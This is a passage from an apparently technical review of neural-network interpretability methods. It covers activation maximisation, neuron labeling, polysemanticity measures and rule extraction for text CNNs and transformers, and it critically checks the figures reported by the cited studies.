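This agrees with the earlier argument that a classifier has little need to separate patterns of the same class. But in topic classification, words that indicate the same class usually also have related meanings, as "goal" and "league" do for sports. In sentiment classification, "well oiled" and "compassionate" support the same class but have unrelated meanings. The clearest clusters therefore come from tasks where it is hard to tell whether units group patterns by class or by meaning.

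The concepts within a unit also became closer in meaning with depth, according to three sets of word vectors. Na and colleagues infer that early layers capture basic text patterns and deeper layers capture more abstract meaning. Part of the trend may arise because they represent a phrase by the average of its words' vectors, and averages lie closer together than the vectors of single words. If word vectors varied independently, the typical distance between two two-word averages would be about 29 percent smaller than between two single words. More of the concepts were phrases in deeper layers, so distances could shrink with depth even if the concepts were no more closely related. Comparing only single words from each layer would remove this effect.

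Looking beyond the top ten sentences and three concepts would also help. Sampling sentences from the whole upper range of a unit's activations, scoring all their candidates and grouping the high scorers by word vector could reveal a second pattern. Without a step like this, the results show that many units have a coherent main meaning, but not whether they also have weaker ones.

### Searching for the ideal input

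Methods that rely on a corpus can find only what the corpus contains. Image researchers avoid this limit by starting with random pixels and repeatedly adjusting them to raise a unit's activation. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) adapted the idea to text in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. One reason was that a neuron might respond to concepts that rarely appear together, and a corpus search could then reveal only some of them.

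Words are harder to adjust than pixels, since there is nothing halfway between "horse" and "house". When Poerner and colleagues adjusted the word vectors directly, the results had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They then gave every vocabulary word a probability at each position $t$ and adjusted the probabilities, but this can produce a blend of many words. Their solution, the Gumbel softmax, adds random noise $\mathbf{g}_t$ to the logarithms of the probabilities $\mathbf{p}_t$ and divides by a temperature $\tau$:

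$$\mathbf{p}'_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \mathbf{p}_t + \mathbf{g}_t}{\tau}\right)$$

Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on one word. Without the noise, two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keep those values at $\tau = 1$, but get 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$.

Poerner and colleagues tested this search on recurrent networks trained on image captions, not on a CNN. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, the five-word inputs the search found gave higher activations than the best five-word sequences in the corpus. One neuron provides the score for predicting "race" as the next word. Its best corpus phrase was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45, while the search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary), with 13.32. They conclude that the neuron responds to both horse and motorbike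 racing, which isn't clear from the corpus phrase alone.

That is an improvement over reading one phrase, although a longer list from the corpus might have included motorbikes too. It is also doubtful that the neuron is polysemantic. Its task is to predict the word "race", and either kind of vehicle or mount is a good reason to predict it, so "racing" seems an adequate label.

The refund filter shows a drawback of searching for a unit's best input. Its best input is "refund useless", which mixes a strong word from each of its two real patterns. An analyst who saw only this input wouldn't know that either word is enough by itself. Restarting the search from different words wouldn't help, because the best word for one slot doesn't depend on the others, so every successful search ends at the same pair.

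In deeper networks, repeated searches for the input that most excites a unit can give different results. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched 60 times for 12-token prompts that excite one neuron in Pythia-12B, a transformer (tokens are words or parts of words). The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron responds to "for example" and "i.e.", and some of the strong prompts combined such phrases, as in "ie for example". Activations above 5 almost always came from prompts of this kind, but Thompson and colleagues also found many other prompts that gave activations up to 5. A search for the maximum favors stronger prompts, so it tends to miss a neuron's weaker patterns.

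Their method also subtracts a penalty for improbable text, which could be useful for text CNNs. Suppose "refund useless" lost 4 of its 8 points for being unnatural, while "refund please" and "totally useless" kept their 5 points each. "Refund useless" would then score 4, below both of the others, and repeated runs of the search could end at either of those two phrases and so find both patterns. No one seems to have tried this on a text CNN. *ContextBench* (2025) lists the Gumbel softmax among early methods that had partial success on smaller language models, and describes keeping the text fluent as one of the task's special difficulties.

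### Nearest words as labels

In *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied input optimisation to text CNNs with several layers. Their networks applied windows of five to word vectors, with three convolutional layers for film reviews (MR) and four for AG News. They interpreted positions in the first layer rather than individual units. Each position has a vector $\mathbf{a}$ containing the activations of all units there.

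For a given text, they chose the three positions that contributed most to the predicted class. For each, they started with random word vectors $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_5$ and adjusted them to produce a similar activation vector $\mathbf{a}'$ by maximising

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}' - \lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{Sim}(\mathbf{x})$$

The second term keeps the vectors from growing without limit, and the third favors similarity among the five vectors. Yuan and colleagues averaged the five and listed the vocabulary words closest to the average. The list included words such as "smartly" and "gritty" for a positive film review, and names such as "Newcastle" and "Toulouse" for a sports report.

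To check the words, the researchers took five for each of the three positions and fed the resulting 15-word text back into the network. It predicted the original class for 93.4 percent of film reviews and 84.3 percent of news texts. Compared with random guessing, the news result is at least as impressive, although they describe the film result as better. A guess is right about half the time with the two film classes and about a quarter of the time with the four news classes.

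These figures measure whether the words indicate the right class, and a list of generic praise would score well for almost any positive review. The method is also poorly suited to finding several patterns, because both the similarity term and the averaging favor a single meaning. For the refund filter, without the similarity term, the ideal vectors point along (1, 0) in the first slot and (0, 1) in the second, so their average points along (1, 1). If the vocabulary also contained "broken" with the vector (1, 1), it would be the closest match, with a cosine similarity of 1 compared with 0.71 for "refund" and "useless". But "broken" would add only 1 to the filter's score in either slot, while "refund" and "useless" each add 4 in their own slots.

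Optimisation isn't needed to interpret a single first-layer unit in a network that reads words, because slot activation vectors work as well there as in a one-layer network. Optimisation makes more sense for deeper layers, which Yuan and colleagues didn't interpret in these experiments.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) found that in a transformer, too, the word nearest to a neuron's optimised input can mislead about what the neuron detects. They optimised a one-word input to activate each of 924 neurons in BERT, without requiring the input to be a real word. The closest real word had an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the optimised input. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit" in the same space. For 99.7 percent of the neurons, another word activated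 the neuron more strongly than the closest word did.

The optimised inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words, and that labels based on words capture only about 3 percent of a neuron's potential. But a network in use receives real words, so a neuron's response to those matters more than its response to impossible inputs. Baeumel and colleagues also mention that the search may have found adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network and have no clear meaning.

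Optimising for groups of neurons worked better. For each of 100 words, they selected the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised an input for the group. The word closest to this input was the original in 67 percent of cases, but in none when the groups had ten neurons. They concede that choosing the groups by word may seem circular. Still, the result suggests that in BERT, a word's meaning is spread over many neurons, each of which probably contributes to many words. The method can't list those words for any one neuron, because it returns a single input.

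### Labels with a statistical test

A more recent approach starts with labels and tests each one on new sentences. In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) trained several networks on AG News and examined the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of the most accurate one, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). This layer receives a summary of the whole text, so its neurons have no slots or windows to inspect.

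For each neuron, they collected the test texts that activated it to at least 80 percent of its maximum, and those that activated it to at most 20 percent. They extracted words typical of the first group, removed any that were also common in the second, and looked up the rest in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning. This gave labels of up to three concepts, such as "software, code, internet". Eleven neurons never activated or got no usable label, which left 53.

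For each neuron, GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences with the concepts and 20 without them. Das and colleagues tested the labels in two rounds, each using half of the sentences. A label passed a round if at least 80 percent of the sentences with its concepts reached the neuron's 80 percent threshold. They report that 31 labels passed the first round and 25 of those passed the second. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, found a significant difference between sentences with and without the concepts for 23 of the 25.

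Testing labels on sentences that weren't used to choose them is a clear advance on the selectivity measure, but the reported numbers don't quite fit together. Twenty of the 25 neurons have a z-score of −3.7796, the most extreme value possible for two groups of ten. It occurs only if every sentence with the concepts scores above every sentence without them. Yet for one of these neurons, 80 percent of the sentences with the concepts and 30 percent of those without them reached the threshold, so at least one sentence without the concepts must have outscored one with them. Fifteen of the 20 neurons show the same inconsistency. The percentages and the tests may come from different thresholds or different sentences, so it would be worth recomputing both from the published code before relying on them.

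The test also has the same gap as the criterion of Na and colleagues, because it shows that the labelled concepts excite the neuron but doesn't rule out that other things do too. The most useful evidence about other patterns comes from sentences without the concepts. For a neuron labelled "company, institution", 40 percent of these sentences still reached the threshold in the second round. Those that did could belong to a second pattern, or the label could be too narrow. Reading them would be the quickest way to find out.

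Odd combinations in a label don't prove that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Two neurons have the label "oil, lipid, monetary_value", which news about oil prices would produce if the dictionary classifies oil as a lipid. "Iraq, corporate_executive" is a better candidate because it seems to combine world news with business. It passed the first round, with 80 percent for sentences with the concepts and 10 percent for those without, but failed the second.

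The sentences GPT-4 wrote for that neuron were supposed to contain its concepts, Iraq and executives. If GPT-4 put both into the same sentence, a high activation could be due to either concept alone or to the combination. Testing the concepts separately would distinguish these cases. If the neuron activated both on sentences that mention only Iraq and on sentences that mention only executives, it would respond to two patterns. If it activated on only one kind, half of the label would be wrong.

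## Checking that a unit is really polysemantic

A researcher can easily split one of a unit's patterns into several by mistake, or report a single pattern and miss others. A convincing list of example phrases doesn't rule out either error.

### One pattern mistaken for several

Some clustering methods split any data they receive. K-means, probably the most widely used, always returns as many clusters as the user asks for. Researchers often choose the number with the silhouette coefficient, which compares a point's average distance $a$ from the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ from the nearest other cluster:

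$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An average silhouette close to 1 indicates well-separated clusters, but a moderately high one doesn't show that there is more than one group. The numbers 1 to 6 are evenly spaced, yet splitting them into 1–3 and 4–6 gives an average silhouette of 0.51. The numbers 1–3 and 11–13, which do form two groups, get 0.87. The silhouette is defined only for two or more clusters, so a method that picks the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette never returns a single cluster. Mean shift can return a single cluster, but not if the bandwidth is too small.

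A filter can also look polysemantic because the corpus lacks phrases that would fall between its clusters. Suppose a filter's slot scores are (1, 5) for "simply perfect" and (5, 1) for "perfect fit". If these are its only detections, mean shift with a bandwidth of 3 finds two clusters, because the points are 5.66 apart. If a larger corpus adds four phrases like "great value" at (3, 3), each is 2.83 from either end, so the mean shift windows all move toward the middle and merge into one cluster. The filter hasn't changed, and "praise" may already have been an adequate label for it.

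Finally, the reader may miss what the patterns have in common, such as the general tone that Na and colleagues saw in the varied complaints that activated one unit. One can test for this by writing phrases that fit the suspected common meaning but none of the listed concepts. If the concepts are "refund", "broken" and "waste", the phrase "arrived two weeks late" should activate a unit that detects dissatisfaction but not one that detects only those three words.

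### Several patterns mistaken for one

Even a long list of top examples can miss a pattern if all the examples come from the same dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences from four datasets by how strongly they activate neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear label. Across all four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron.

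A control casts doubt on this apparent evidence that the neurons are polysemantic. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked the sentences along random directions, which are random weighted sums of all 768 neurons. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or was a random sample.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
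|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's ranking | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction's ranking | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sample | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most isn't evidence that training gave it a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues favor the explanation that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors that share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so these neighbors differ between datasets.

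Some of the patterns may come from sentences that activate the neuron only weakly compared with sentences from another dataset. When the researchers compared the top ten sentences from two datasets, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. Applying the same text filter threshold to every corpus avoids this problem.

They also looked at the whole range of activations by dividing each dataset's sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In any one dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of the neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent of the pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance. A few of the associations therefore seem to be general, while most depend on the dataset.

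### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity with a single number. They worked with an image network. For each channel, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most and convert each into 512 numbers with CLIP, a model that gives matching images and texts similar vectors. K-means divides the patches into two to five clusters, whichever number gives the highest average silhouette. Three scores describe the result:

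- $S$ is the average silhouette, or zero if it is negative.
- $Q$ measures how well the clusters match the classes of the images. It is $2I/(H_1 + H_2)$, where $I$ is the information that clusters and classes share, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two groupings. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly.
- $D$ measures how easy the clusters are to name. CLIP compares each cluster's average vector with 1,602 short texts, and $D$ is the average gap between the best and second-best match.

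Gupta and Kumar compare each score with 20 scores from randomised data, which form its null distribution. They express the difference from the null mean in standard deviations, $z$, and convert it with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, so that a score at chance level becomes 0.5. The index is the product

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sigma(z_S)\,\sigma(z_Q)\,\sigma(z_D)$$

Gupta and Kumar multiply the three scores so that a channel needs all three kinds of evidence, but this requirement is not strict. A channel at chance on all three gets 0.125. A channel with perfect $S$ and $Q$ but chance-level $D$ gets 0.5, the same as one that is 1.35 standard deviations above chance on all three.

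Gupta and Kumar tested the index on layer3 and layer4, the last two stages of ResNet-50. The chance that a real channel scores higher than a randomised one (the AUROC) was 0.940 for layer3 and 0.987 for layer4. (One sentence gives 0.599 for layer4, probably by mistake, since the results table and the introduction both give about 0.99.) More than three-quarters of the channels in layer3 scored lower than the median channel in layer4, and they conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth.

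However, these results show only that real channels differ from random data, not that they have several meanings. A channel that detects dog faces could get a high score if its clusters follow breeds and each breed is a class. $D$ wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't compare the clusters with each other. Two clusters that both match "dog" can score as high as a "dog" cluster and a "car" cluster.

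The null distribution for $S$ is also a problem. Gupta and Kumar say they produced it by rotating all the patch vectors together, but this preserves distances, so K-means should find equally good clusters and every channel should score at about chance level. That is hard to reconcile with their report that $S$ alone perfectly separated real layer4 channels from randomised ones. If they actually rotated each vector separately, the vectors would scatter in all directions, and even 50 dog faces would probably look clustered by comparison.

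The index may rise with depth partly because $Q$ and $D$ give higher scores to channels whose features match classes. Gupta and Kumar report that high-scoring channels in layer3 respond to textures and simple shapes, and those in layer4 to objects and their parts. Objects are more likely to match a class, so a layer3 channel that mixes two unrelated textures could easily get a low score.

Gupta and Kumar used a patch-swap experiment to test whether the clusters affect the channel's behavior. For each of ten high-scoring layer4 channels, they replaced the image patch that most activated the channel. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range. Patches from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel lowered it. Placing a matching patch elsewhere in the image made almost no difference.

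Gupta and Kumar take this as causal evidence for the clusters, but the drop with patches from the other cluster is odd. One of their channels responds to column-like shapes and to foliage. If these patterns are independent, foliage should excite the channel about as much as columns do. Perhaps a patch excites the channel only in suitable surroundings, or the two clusters aren't independent patterns. Testing each patch on a neutral background would help distinguish these explanations.

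The rankings are also unstable. Using 10 to 40 patches instead of 50 gave rank correlations of only 0.21 to 0.42 with the original ranking, and changing the text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 for $D$. The index could help choose channels for closer inspection, but a high value is not enough to call a channel polysemantic.

### Five descriptions per unit

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, describe a method that gives each unit of a language model several descriptions. PRISM works as follows:

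1. Rank text excerpts from a web corpus by the unit's average activation, and take 1,000 spread evenly over the top 1 percent.
2. Convert the excerpts into vectors with a sentence-embedding model, and divide them into five clusters with K-means.
3. Give a large language model the 20 most activating excerpts of each cluster, with the strongest words in brackets, and ask what they have in common.

The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, and a low score indicates a polysemantic unit. For example, OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

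PRISM always makes five clusters. Kopf and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because the clusters of a monosemantic unit will get similar descriptions. This holds only if the descriptions are accurate, so the researchers test each one. A language model writes ten texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts. One measure is AUC, here the chance that a text written for the description activates the unit more than a control text does. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

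As a check, they also scored descriptions of unrelated sentences and descriptions from other neurons, including for GPT-2 XL.

| Source of the five descriptions | AUC of the best one | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

An older method that gives each neuron one description scored 0.64. Kopf and colleagues emphasise PRISM's score of 0.85, but that score counts only the best of five descriptions. This selection gives PRISM an advantage, since even the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons scores 0.65. The average PRISM description scored only 0.01 higher than the older method's.

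The best description is the least relevant to polysemanticity, because a monosemantic unit would have one good description too. The other four PRISM descriptions average 0.60, compared with 0.49 for descriptions from other neurons, so they seem to contain some information, but not much. A unit is a good candidate for polysemanticity if at least two dissimilar descriptions score well.

Without that requirement, poor descriptions can make a unit look polysemantic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions of a neuron were often hardly more alike than random ones, and Kopf and colleagues suggest that the model's neurons respond to more diverse concepts. But the average AUC for that model was 0.52, about chance, and inaccurate descriptions would also differ from one another. One of the researchers labelled six units by hand and rated how mixed they were, and the ratings agreed well with PRISM's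 scores. Six units are too few to be conclusive.

These scores also barely penalise a description for leaving out a pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of a concept's labels at random and checked whether various scores fell noticeably. Their version of the difference in average activation fell noticeably for only 60 percent of units, and the kind of AUC that PRISM uses did so for only 53 percent. A description that covers only one of two equally common patterns likewise leaves out half of the examples it should include.

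They recommend measures such as the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of detections that fit the label and the share of texts fitting the label that the filter detects. If a filter detects two equally common patterns and the label describes only one, these shares are 0.5 and 1, so the F1 score is 0.67, compared with 1 for a complete label. The F1 score is easy to compute for a text filter because the threshold already defines what counts as a detection.

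### Labels for random networks

A label can predict a unit's activations well even if those activations have nothing to do with training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia transformers with copies whose weights were replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and had a language model label 100 units of each autoencoder. They scored each label by showing the language model texts with marked words and asking whether the marks matched the label.

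In the largest network, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. In an ordinary random network, a word has the same vector each time, so a unit can respond reliably to that word and get an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that units from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas in trained networks the range of tokens widened in deeper layers.

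Heap and colleagues claim only that the average label score doesn't reveal the difference between trained and random networks, not that trained networks contain nothing more. The gap was larger in small networks, and they mention an earlier study that found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, so a one-layer text CNN might show one too. Still, any label score, including the count of more than 90 percent interpretable units in character-level CNNs, needs a comparison with the same procedure on random weights.

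### Tests for a text CNN

The five tests below combine these checks with the pattern-finding methods described earlier. Most seem untried on text CNNs.

| Test | Done on text CNNs? | Closest work on other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the clustering with other bandwidths and training seeds | Apparently not; Jacovi and colleagues show one clustering | Gupta and Kumar varied the settings of their index |
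| Compare with random-weight filters | Apparently not | Heap and colleagues, on transformers |
| Use a second corpus with the same network | Apparently not | Bolukbasi and colleagues, on BERT |
| Swap words to move an n-gram between clusters | Partly; Jacovi and colleagues swapped words to find n-grams below the threshold | Gupta and Kumar, with image patches |
| Mask one pattern only | Apparently not; Jacovi and colleagues zeroed all values below the threshold | Haider and colleagues masked activation ranges in GPT-2 |

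The first test begins by clustering the detections at, say, ten bandwidths and noting which groupings persist. The next step is to check whether a single pattern could have produced them. This can be done by generating artificial slot activation vectors from one Gaussian distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real ones, discarding those below the threshold, and clustering the rest. If the artificial data splits as readily as the real data, the real clusters are poor evidence of several patterns.

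Retraining from different random seeds can show whether the same patterns tend to share a filter. Filter 3 in one network needn't correspond to filter 3 in another, so the comparison is whether a given pair of patterns shares any filter in each network. If each of two positive patterns falls at random into one of five positive filters, they share a filter 20 percent of the time. The chance that they would do so in at least four out of five networks is less than 1 percent, so that result would suggest a systematic cause. If they rarely share a filter again, the original filter is still polysemantic, but the combination was probably accidental.

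The random-weight control matters because slot clusters can arise without any training. Suppose that each slot of a three-word filter gives a score of 5 to a random 1 percent of words and 0 to the rest, and that the detection threshold is 5. If words occur independently, 99 percent of detections contain exactly one word that scores 5, and these detections form three clusters at (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The filter responds to unrelated words, so it may well count as polysemantic even though it is untrained.

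The control replaces the filter's weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, and keeps the trained word vectors. The random filter's threshold can be set simply by taking the same number of top-scoring n-grams as for the real filter. Purity isn't a sensible basis for this threshold, since the output weights were trained for the real filter. If trained filters have no more clusters than random ones, and their clusters are no easier to label, training probably didn't produce the mixture.

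Scoring n-grams from a second corpus, with the same network and threshold, can reveal missing patterns or fill gaps between clusters. For example, a network trained on restaurant reviews could be applied to electronics reviews, where "go wrong" may follow "can't" less often. Scores for words that are new to the network may be less meaningful than those for familiar words, because training never adjusted their vectors.

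If a filter detects two separate patterns, swapping words one at a time to turn one pattern into the other should make the score fall and then recover. In the invented refund filter, "refund please" scores 5. Replacing "refund" with "totally" lowers the score to 2, below the threshold of 3, and then replacing "please" with "useless" raises it back to 5. Swapping the words in the other order gives "refund useless", which scores 8, so the drop doesn't appear. In a one-layer network, the slot scores determine these results in advance, so swaps are more useful for testing labels. For example, if a cluster is labeled "asks for money back", you can check whether other words for a refund score as the label predicts.

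The last test measures what each pattern contributes to the output. Whenever the winning n-gram belongs to the pattern, it is removed and the pooled value is recomputed from the n-grams outside the pattern. Setting the pooled value to zero instead can exaggerate the effect. For example, in a review with both "refund please" and "totally useless", masking either phrase leaves a pooled value of 5, so the prediction doesn't change.

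All the patterns of a filter share its output weights, so at equal scores they shift the prediction by the same amount in the same direction, but masking them can have different consequences. In the earlier example of patterns from opposite classes, masking P in filter A changes a total of +5 to 0, so the network no longer classifies the text as positive. Masking Q in the same filter changes −5 to −10, which only makes a correct negative prediction more confident. If masking a pattern has little effect on any prediction, the filter still detects the pattern, but the classifier doesn't depend on this filter to use it.

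## Turning filters into explanations and rules

After finding a filter's patterns, an analyst writes them down in a form that other people can use, such as a description of each filter, an explanation of one prediction, or a set of rules that replaces the whole classifier. Polysemantic filters cause problems mainly when the write-up gives a filter's name or number instead of the phrase that activated it.

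### A summary for each filter

Jacovi and colleagues propose a summary with three parts:

1. The class that the filter supports.
2. The threshold, with its purity (how often detections agree with the network's prediction) and its coverage.
3. A list of patterns, with one entry per cluster. Each entry contains the cluster's top n-grams with their slot scores, and below each n-gram the negative n-grams that score lowest.

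The summary of the Yelp filter would therefore have one entry for phrases like "am so grateful" and another for phrases like "go wrong when".

The negative n-grams can show that a label is too broad. One electronics filter gives "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42 but "is probably good" only 3.44, below the threshold. The filter penalises hedges as well as negations, which the label "praise" wouldn't suggest.

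Adding the filter's output weights to the summary would help, since the class alone doesn't show how much influence the filter has. Length is a bigger problem. The summaries would contain 12,000 phrases for a network with 300 filters, two clusters per filter, five n-grams per cluster and three negative n-grams for each n-gram.

### Explaining one prediction

To explain a single prediction, Jacovi and colleagues list only the n-grams that pass their filter's threshold. In one example, their ten-filter network classified a scathing electronics review as negative. Each filter selected an n-gram, but only "sucked was not", "did n't work" and "a bad product" passed. The explanation leaves out "work overall a", which scored 3.59 in a positive filter, although the network still used that score in its prediction.

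The slot scores for "sucked was not" show that "not" contributes 1.32 and "sucked" only 0.98. But "not" belongs to the reviewer's next remark, that the product was not loud, so the evidence combines words from two remarks that happen to be adjacent.

This kind of explanation works for polysemantic filters because the phrase shows which pattern occurred. The exceptions are phrases like "go wrong when", which look odd as evidence of praise. Printing a few neighbouring words, as in "can't go wrong when", solves that.

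In their SHAP study, Zhao and colleagues also explain predictions by phrases, but they keep all the filters instead of applying a threshold. They assign each pooled value's SHAP score to the n-gram that produced it. Because several filters often pick the same words, they merge overlapping n-grams and add up the scores. In one review, "am extremely pleased with" scores 3.749, although no single filter contributes more than 0.666.

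They expect each filter to capture one specific meaning, and some of their examples fit this. Filter 45 picks "horrible" in one review and "worse" in another. Filter 86, however, picks "no problems" in one review, with a score of +1.192, and "never disconnect" in another, with a score of −0.206.

Filter 86's weight has the same sign in both reviews because the output layer is linear, even though the filter may appear to mix praise with complaints. SHAP compares each pooled value with the filter's average, so one of the two phrases must have scored below average. That phrase is most likely "never disconnect", which max pooling may have selected only because the review contained no strong match. For the same reason, "complained" can get a positive score (+0.289) in a filter that detects complaints, if the filter usually finds stronger complaints. Printing the pooled value and the filter's average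 beside each score would prevent such misreadings.

For an overview of the whole classifier, Zhao and colleagues rank n-grams instead of filters, so they don't need to name any filter. They rank the n-grams in each review by SHAP score and note when an n-gram is among the top $k$. If it achieves this in $m$ reviews, with ranks $r_1, \dots, r_m$, its overall score is

$$\frac{1}{m+k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{k+1-r_i}{k}$$

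With $k = 5$, an n-gram that ranks first in a single review scores 1/6, or 0.17, while one with ranks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 scores 0.46. "Easy" and "very pleased with" score highest for praise, and "poor" and "waste" for complaints. The list is easy to read, but it doesn't show which phrases the network treats as interchangeable.

Zhao and colleagues write in their later Yelp study that the n-grams each filter selects have "extremely similar meanings and structures", but their tables are less uniform. In the five most positive reviews, one filter selected "valley", "weekends", "morning", "morning" and "afternoon", and another selected "spicy", "seated", "patio", "friendly" and "relaxing". The first seems to detect times, with "valley" as a possible leftover, but the second has no obvious common meaning. Slot activation vectors can't help here because each of these filters covers one word and so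 has only one slot. An analyst would instead have to apply a threshold and then compare the word vectors.

### Reading politeness strategies off the filters

General claims about what a network has learned usually require naming its units. Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, named filters to learn how people make requests sound polite. They trained a CNN on 1,523 requests between Wikipedia editors, each labelled polite or impolite. The network had 75 filters each for windows of three, four and five words. On 436 test requests it reached 85.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.6 percent for an older classifier that used features from linguistic theories of politeness.

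For each filter, they read the requests that activated it most and looked for a common strategy. They call each filter's group of requests an activation cluster. Because a cluster contains everything that one filter responds to, two patterns in the same filter end up in the same cluster.

Many filters matched known strategies, such as thanking or greeting. Indefinite pronouns ("am i missing something here?") and insistent punctuation ("helllo?????") were new strategies, and both make a request less polite.

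Adding both to the older classifier raised its accuracy from 82.6 to 83.8 percent, only about five more correct answers out of 436. Aubakirova and Bansal attribute about half of the gain to removing some weak pronoun features at the same time. The politeness scores are better evidence. Requests with insistent punctuation averaged −0.71, while the least polite strategy on the older list averaged −0.43. This finding would hold even if the filter that suggested it also detected something else.

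One filter responded to "would you", "could you" and "do you mind", and also to requests like "can this be reported to london grid, please?" Aubakirova and Bansal suggest that a later "please" makes "can" as polite as "would". This filter can't detect that combination, because six words separate "can" from "please" and the longest window covers five, so the activation must have come from one part of the request. Checking which window had the highest activation would show which part. If it was the beginning, "can" and "would" may belong to one broad pattern of polite questions. If it was the end, "please" is probably a second pattern.

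### Is a filter an "and" or an "or"?

Rules describe a filter more explicitly than names do. In *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, Libovický (2019) tried to replace the filters of a film-review classifier with lists of words. The network had 500 filters for each window size. He listed the highest-scoring words for each slot in a filter. For one three-word filter, the first list begins with "yawn" and "incoherent", the second with "disappointing" and "acquit", and the third with "heather" and "boredom".

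He then interpreted every filter both as an "and", which matches when the text has one word from each list, side by side, and as an "or", which matches when the text has any word from any list. Each matching filter counts toward the class its output weight favors, and the class with more support is the prediction. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Longest window | Network | "And" rules | "Or" rules | New classifier on the "and"/"or" features |
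|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 83.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| 3 words | 87.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
| 5 words | 87.8 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 85.9 |

With one-word windows, the two interpretations are identical and nearly match the network. With longer windows, both score about six points below it, and Libovický concludes that neither is entirely correct. One would expect this from filters like the invented refund filter, which can act as either, depending on the threshold. The "and" rules also use combinations that hardly anyone writes, such as "yawn disappointing boredom". A list of patterns, such as "refund please" or "totally useless", avoids both problems because it contains only combinations from real texts.

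The last column comes from a linear classifier that Libovický trained on the word features. He concludes that it recovers the network's performance, but with one-word windows it is 2.8 points more accurate than the network, so the two can't be making the same predictions. It is a new classifier built from the same words, and its accuracy doesn't show how the network works.

### Rules from the output layer

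*A Simple Convolutional Neural Network with Rule Extraction* (Bologna, 2019) measured how often the rules and the network agree. The network classified short film reviews with 120 filters, 40 each for windows of one, two and three words. After training, Bologna passed each pooled value through a staircase function, which rounds it down to the nearest step. The prediction can then change only when a value crosses the edge of a step, so an algorithm can use thresholds to describe regions with the same prediction. Each rule is a list of conditions that each require one filter to reach a threshold or stay below it.

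In cross-validation, the rules matched the network's classification on about 96 percent of test reviews and were correct on 73.7 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for the network. Decision trees that Bologna trained to imitate the network matched it on at most 63 percent. The rules' closer match required around 570 rules with about 5,000 conditions in total, or nearly nine per rule.

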